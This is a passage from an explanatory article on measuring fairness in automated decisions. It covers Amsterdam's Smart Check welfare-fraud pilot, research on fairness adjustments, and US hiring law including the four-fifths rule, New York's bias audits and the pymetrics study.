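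Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another year of testing but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. More testing might not have given officials the certainty they wanted. TUe (2026), a Dutch report on algorithms and discrimination, finds that lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how far such measurements match the legal test.

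### What failed

The pilot is poor evidence that a fairness criterion hurt people. The false positive shares were unequal in live use, so the harm, whatever its size, occurred while the criterion was unmet. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality. It is a less natural explanation for the reversal between men and women, because the city reweighted only by nationality, and men still did worse on past data after the reweighting.

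The choice of fairness criterion mattered more before the pilot than during it. If the city had compared the share of flags that were wrong in each group, it would have found the original model unfair to Dutch applicants and had no reason to shift the burden towards them. But choosing a different criterion would not have made the model better at finding faulty applications.

A clearer problem is that live applicants differed from the people in the training files. A model trained on files of which half are investigation-worthy will overstate the risk in a population where few are. If the two populations differ only in that proportion, the correction is

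real odds = odds given by the score × (real base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

Suppose 7 percent of live applications deserve an investigation. A score of 0.56 then corresponds to odds of 1.27 × 0.075, or a risk of about 9 percent. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only people with a real risk of at least 56 percent. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was probably too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations but not necessarily the bias.

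The labels are harder to repair. The training files covered only people whom someone had already suspected, so the model learned to tell guilty suspects from innocent ones and had no data on ordinary applicants. That alone can create a false difference between groups. In a hypothetical city with 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, each group submits 50 faulty applications. Caseworkers catch all 100 but also wrongly investigate 56 Dutch and 33 non-Dutch applicants. In the resulting files, 47 percent of the Dutch cases and 60 percent of the non-Dutch cases are investigation-worthy, although the groups are equally risky. A model trained on these files would rate non-Dutch applicants as riskier because caseworkers had wrongly investigated more Dutch ones. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam, but it fits both the percentages in the city's data and the direction of the caseworkers'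 errors.

Employees also decided which of the model's flags were mistakes. If they confirmed weak flags on foreigners more readily than weak flags on Dutch people, the records would show fewer false positives for foreigners. The model would then look biased against the Dutch, and reweighting could not reveal that the employees had applied different standards to the two groups.

Checking some applications at random would help fill the gap in the training files by showing how often problems turn up in ordinary applications. Groot Wassink later announced a pilot for the city's human checks in a 2024 letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*. The pilot would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias plays a role. Random selection wouldn't stop investigators from judging the same evidence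 differently, and it means investigating people whom nobody suspects.

### Whether to score applicants at all

In March 2022, before any of these results, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives, had told the city to stop. It argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the use of age and the lack of democratic control. The city removed age and some other variables and continued the experiment.

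Equal error shares would not have resolved the council's objection, which was to scoring applicants at all. De Zwart held a similar view and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. But the 3 percent figure is a weaker argument than it looks, because the city was also looking for honest mistakes that lead to debts, and it was going to investigate some applicants with or without a model.

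Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, argues against the decision to stop because the city returned to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. He thinks most of de Zwart's objections apply to the caseworkers too. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than staff whose bias nobody had tried to correct. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminated, and says the council had always said so.

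Berkers and Chen are right that stopping a model does not make the alternative fair. But the pilot didn't show that Smart Check was better than the caseworkers, and without such evidence the objections of the people it would score deserve a lot of weight. People who don't receive benefits may misjudge those objections. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys that asked more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain whether they would accept faster welfare decisions by AI even if more claims were wrongly refused. Benefit recipients were less willing to accept this than other people, who overestimated recipients' trust in AI even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

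### Fairness adjustments in eight domains

Amsterdam is a single case with a small pilot. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested one adjustment much more widely, though only on existing datasets. The adjustment sets a separate threshold for each group without changing the trained model, here to bring the groups' selection rates closer together. Narla applied it to two or three types of model in each of eight evaluations, two of which used the same law school data. The results for one type, gradient boosting, are gaps in selection rates between the most and least flagged groups, in percentage points.

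| Data | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 86 | 57 |
| Income | 30 | 37 |
| Law school | 35 | 3 |
| School maths | 24 | 22 |
| Health survey | 9 | 1 |
| Consumer loans | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Farm business loans | 0.9 | 3.1 |

Across all the models, the adjustment narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap began above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it began below 5. Narla concludes that developers should measure the existing disparity before trying to correct it. That is sensible, but the evidence that the adjustment does harm when the gap is already small is weak. Those three gaps grew by only 0.1 to 2.2 points, all in the two lending datasets, and a gap that starts near zero has little room to shrink.

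The failures at the other end were mostly measurement problems. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and groups that small determined the 86-point gap. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people, the COMPAS gap fell from 36 to 20 points, the income gap fell from 30 to 8, and the adjustment worked in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure came from a model that had nearly memorized its training records. Its gap on new students rose from 24 to 36 points when thresholds were chosen on those same records, but fell below 1 when they were chosen on records not used in training.

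A narrower gap is a success in these counts, but the consumer loans show why that can mislead. Before the adjustment, the model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. Afterwards it flagged about 40 percent of borrowers in every quarter, up from under 4 percent overall, although only 20 percent of borrowers defaulted. A lender that followed the adjusted model would turn away far more poor applicants than before. Narla notes that the adjusted version also used a different measure of accuracy to choose its thresholds, so the fairness requirement may not account for all of the increase.

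Narla also recommends monitoring models after launch with a running total of how far the gap exceeds 10 points. In a simulation, this method detected five models that had stayed within the 10-point limit at first and then drifted. The simulation set the size of the drift in advance, so it can't show how often fairness decays in practice. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, finds little evidence on how public-sector systems behave once they are in use. In Amsterdam, a monitor would have had to distinguish drift from chance using about 1,600 applications, and employees' judgements of the flagged applications would still have determined what counted as an error.

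## Hiring: selection rates as a legal test

Amsterdam chose its fairness criterion freely. American employers have had one in official guidance since 1978, when four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' *four-fifths rule*, a hiring procedure has an *adverse impact* on a group if the group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the rate for the most selected group. This is a loose form of demographic parity, measured as a ratio:

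impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a screening test passes 120 of 200 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The rates are 60 and 45 percent, so the impact ratio is 0.75, which is below the limit. The next question is whether chance could explain the gap. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use the standard check:

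z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the combined selection rate (55 percent). This gives a z of about −2.5. A value below −1.96 or above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, so the hiring test has an adverse impact. If only 40 white and 20 Black applicants had taken it, with the same pass rates, z would be −1.1 and the gap could easily be due to chance.

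The ratio of selection rates can be misleading when both rates are very low or very high. If an employer hires 4 percent of one group and 3 percent of another, the ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold, although the rates differ by only one percentage point. If a test passes 95 percent of one group and 80 percent of another, the ratio is 0.84, above the threshold, although people in the second group fail four times as often.

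### From Griggs to business necessity

The rule gets its importance from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case about a diploma requirement that had little to do with the work. The Supreme Court held that a neutral-looking requirement can violate Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, even if the employer meant no harm. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. A case has up to three steps:

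1. Applicants show that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Applicants can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

The law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer (2026) gives the example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds, which excludes more women than men. A warehouse might be able to justify it, but an accounting firm could not. The four-fifths rule applies only to the first step. It isn't binding even there, because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, acknowledges in its regulatory plan that it can issue binding rules under that law only on procedure, records and reporting.

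The second step matters because of infra-marginality. If schools have prepared one group worse than another, an accurate test with one cut-off can fail the four-fifths rule, so the employer needs a chance to explain the disparity. A tool that picks applicants at random, by contrast, passes the rule because its impact ratios are close to 1. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that résumé screeners can likewise look neutral simply because they are bad at the task.

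### New York's bias audits

New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to disclose the ratio. Under Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since 2023, an independent auditor must test each tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it could still be sued under other laws.

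*Applied and Filtered* cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, who checked 391 employers and found that only 5 percent had posted an audit. Of the posted audits, 96 percent reported impact ratios above 0.80. Employers that posted none weren't necessarily breaking the law, because each employer largely decides for itself whether its tools are covered. But an employer with low ratios has an obvious reason to decide that its tools aren't covered, so the high pass rate is weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

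### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained much better data from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score, and the company recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average about 58 percent of applicants. Employers were unlikely to have a human look at the other applications. The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

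Across all these applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. Every group passed the four-fifths rule, as the company's own researchers had reported. The researchers repeated the test for each position with enough data on race.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
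|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio over all applications | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These counts include a correction for testing hundreds of positions at once, which would otherwise produce many false alarms. Without the correction, 17.6 percent of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 8.5 percent on Asian applicants. The disparities were large in the affected positions, where the 11,513 extra recommendations amount to 29 for every 100 Black applications.

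pymetrics had tried to prevent this. It aimed to remove bias from every model, and outside researchers whom it paid found that the seven models they inspected had constraints against adverse impact built into their training. Amsterdam's model likewise looked balanced on past data and then went wrong on live applicants. The study can't say whether the cause was the same.

It also can't show whether the models were good at choosing employees, because the researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. Some of the gaps could therefore come from accurate predictions, although for a set of online games that would take a validation study to be believable. Only 40 percent of applicants stated their race, and many applied from outside the United States, where Title VII mostly doesn't apply. The results show where an American regulator would have reason to investigate, and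 Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that adverse impact doesn't prove a violation.

The study also found that some applicants were rejected everywhere they applied, a harm that impact ratios don't measure. About 10 percent of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation. With an average rejection rate of 42 percent, independent decisions would have produced roughly 3 percent. The models all used the same game results, so a person who scored badly with one employer tended to score badly with others. In an earlier experiment, Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 made-up applications to large American companies and found that applicants were rejected by every company they applied to about as often as independent decisions would predict.

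### How pooling misleads

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains the difference between the two analyses with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. In the invented numbers below, Vendor 1 follows that pattern, while Vendor 2 treats the races identically in each job.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate / white rate |
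|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1, warehouse | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 1.40 |
| Vendor 1, finance | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Vendor 1, pooled | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |
| Vendor 2, warehouse | 120 of 150 | 40 of 50 | 1.00 |
| Vendor 2, finance | 15 of 50 | 45 of 150 | 1.00 |
| Vendor 2, pooled | 135 of 200 | 85 of 200 | 0.63 |

A pooled audit clears Vendor 1, which has a large disparity in both jobs, and flags Vendor 2, which has no disparity in either. Vendor 2's pooled gap arises only because more of its Black applicants applied for the job that was harder to get.

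In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, says that Vendor 1's pattern is roughly what they found. The published figures suggest something slightly different. Only 0.5 percent of positions had an adverse impact on white applicants, so it seems the average hid large gaps in some jobs mostly because it included many jobs with small ones.

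New York's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and the city's worked example appears to combine all of it. An employer can then post a passing audit that gives no information about its own jobs. *Applied and Filtered* found a similar problem at a public employment agency in Barcelona. Women were 51.5 percent of registrants and 49.8 percent of people hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. But the ratio was 0.76 for shortlisting to full-time jobs and 0.79 for mid-salary jobs.

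The Supreme Court ruled on pooling selection rates across stages in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). In a state agency's promotion process, 54 percent of Black candidates and 80 percent of white candidates passed a written exam. The agency then promoted 23 percent of the Black candidates and 14 percent of the white candidates. The Court held that these final promotion rates were no defence against a claim by the Black candidates who had failed the exam.

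Testing each job separately can also mislead. In a job with 20 Black applicants, even a large disparity may not be statistically significant, so an employer with many jobs of that size could discriminate in all of them and pass every test. An auditor needs to look at individual jobs first and then combine the evidence from similar ones, comparing applicants only with others who applied for the same job.

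### Equal callbacks in biased records

*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an employer can avoid the problem by balancing the records it uses to train a model. Its data come from an experiment on age discrimination, in which economists sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities, varying the applicant's age but keeping skills and experience comparable. Employers called back 19 percent of the younger applicants, aged about 30, and 14 percent of the older ones, aged about 50 or 65.

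That is an impact ratio of 0.75, although the four-fifths rule doesn't cover age. The researchers gave both groups equivalent qualifications, so infra-marginality can't explain the gap, and unequal selection rates in an experiment like this do measure discrimination.

Sariola and colleagues trained models to imitate the employers' decisions. To balance the training data, they randomly deleted records of older applicants without a callback until both age groups had the same callback rate. They then compared false positive rates. A false positive is an applicant whom the model would call back but who, according to the records, should not have had a callback. On the original records, the balanced model appeared to favour older applicants by 3.1 percentage points.

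But those records contain the employers' prejudice, so the researchers estimated which decisions had depended most on age and reversed them until callback rates were equal. Measured against the corrected records, the same model favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points. For a second type of model, a neural network, the gap was 9.5 points, which the paper's summary reports as "10 percent". Deleting records had made the totals equal, but training on the remaining ones still led the model to pass over good older applicants.

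Correcting the training records as well reduced the first model's gap to 1.7 points. This probably overstates the method's benefit, since the researchers used the same procedure to correct the records for training and for testing. The models were also poor predictors, with an AUC below 0.6. The reversal is still a good reason to distrust any audit that assumes an employer's past decisions were correct.

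### The ban on separate cut-offs

In the example at the start of this section, the employer could reach an impact ratio of 0.8 by passing three more Black applicants. The most efficient way to do so is usually to set a lower cut-off for that group, as with the constrained rules for Broward County. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-off scores, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to *race norming*, in which public job agencies had ranked test takers only against others of the same race.

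The same statute therefore requires an employer to justify a disparity and bans the simplest way to remove it. Throwing out the test results can also be illegal. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates, and white firefighters sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for them, holding that an employer needs strong evidence that it would lose a disparate impact case before taking such a step because of race.

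Employers have more freedom before anyone takes the test. They can recruit more widely, drop questions that do little to predict performance, or lower the cut-off for everyone and rely more on interviews. They can also compare models that predict about equally well, choose the one with the smallest disparity, and apply it to all applicants with one cut-off. Courts have not settled how far an employer may consider race when choosing between models, but doing so is much safer legally than changing an individual's score.

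*Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) proposes a *partial ranking*. The employer estimates how uncertain and how biased its past data are, gives each candidate a range instead of a single score, and ranks one candidate above another only when the evidence supports it. The usual hiring process decides between candidates whom the data can't separate. This avoids ranking candidates on weak evidence, but the ranges can reflect differences between groups, and a court might see that as adjusting scores by race.

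According to ASE, an employers' association, the Supreme Court has allowed voluntary affirmative action as a temporary measure against a clear imbalance in a traditionally segregated job, if it doesn't unduly harm other employees. The EEOC has withdrawn its guidelines on such plans. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action* explains that the withdrawal doesn't make the plans illegal, but employers can no longer rely on the guidelines for protection.

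### The federal retreat

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law. A 2025 executive order directed agencies to abandon it wherever possible, and the EEOC ended its disparate impact investigations, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on June 9 that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. The opinion would also make cases harder to win, because workers would have to prove which practice caused a disparity and identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer, including on cost, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

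The opinion doesn't change the statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still be liable and that workers can still sue without the government's help. The EEOC planned to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but no final rule seems to have appeared by early December. In October the commission withdrew its 2012 guidance on rejecting applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). In December it voted 2–1 to stop collecting data on the race and sex of companies' workers, data it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*).

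Private lawsuits therefore matter more. The most important is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued in 2023 after companies that used Workday's software rejected him more than 100 times. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. The judge has allowed the case to proceed on the theory that a vendor that screens applicants for employers can itself count as an employer. Dunham reported that in June 2026 the judge was considering whether Workday could also be liable under California law. No court has yet found that the software discriminates.

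Some states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers or applicants, and California's regulations apply its employment discrimination law to automated tools. The EU's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk, which will require providers to examine their data for bias and manage the risks. The EU has postponed these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act contains no numerical test like the four-fifths rule.

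### A cheap warning sign

The best argument for comparing selection rates is that almost anyone can do it with only the numbers of applicants and selections in each group. Comparing error rates requires knowing how rejected applicants would have performed, which nobody finds out, and the performance ratings of those hired may reflect a manager's prejudices. The employer has the test, the scores and the personnel files, so it makes sense to ask the employer to explain a large gap in selection rates.

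The Justice Department worries that employers will hire to equalize selection rates so that they don't have to justify a disparity. This concern is reasonable, especially for a small company that can't afford a validation study. But the law already bans the crudest ways of doing this, race-based cut-offs and score adjustments, and an employer can defend a job-related test at any impact ratio. Giving up the data would also hurt employers. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* quotes a lawyer who points out that figures on race and sex can help either side in a discrimination case.

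A low ratio of selection rates should lead to inexpensive follow-up checks before anyone changes the selection rule. If an employer selects Black applicants at a lower rate and those it hires perform better than their white colleagues, the combined test that Gaebler and Goel used on police stops would suggest that Black applicants face a higher bar. An auditor can also send a screening tool matched résumés that differ only in signs of race, sex or age. Unequal selection rates are then hard to explain away because the applicants' qualifications are equal.
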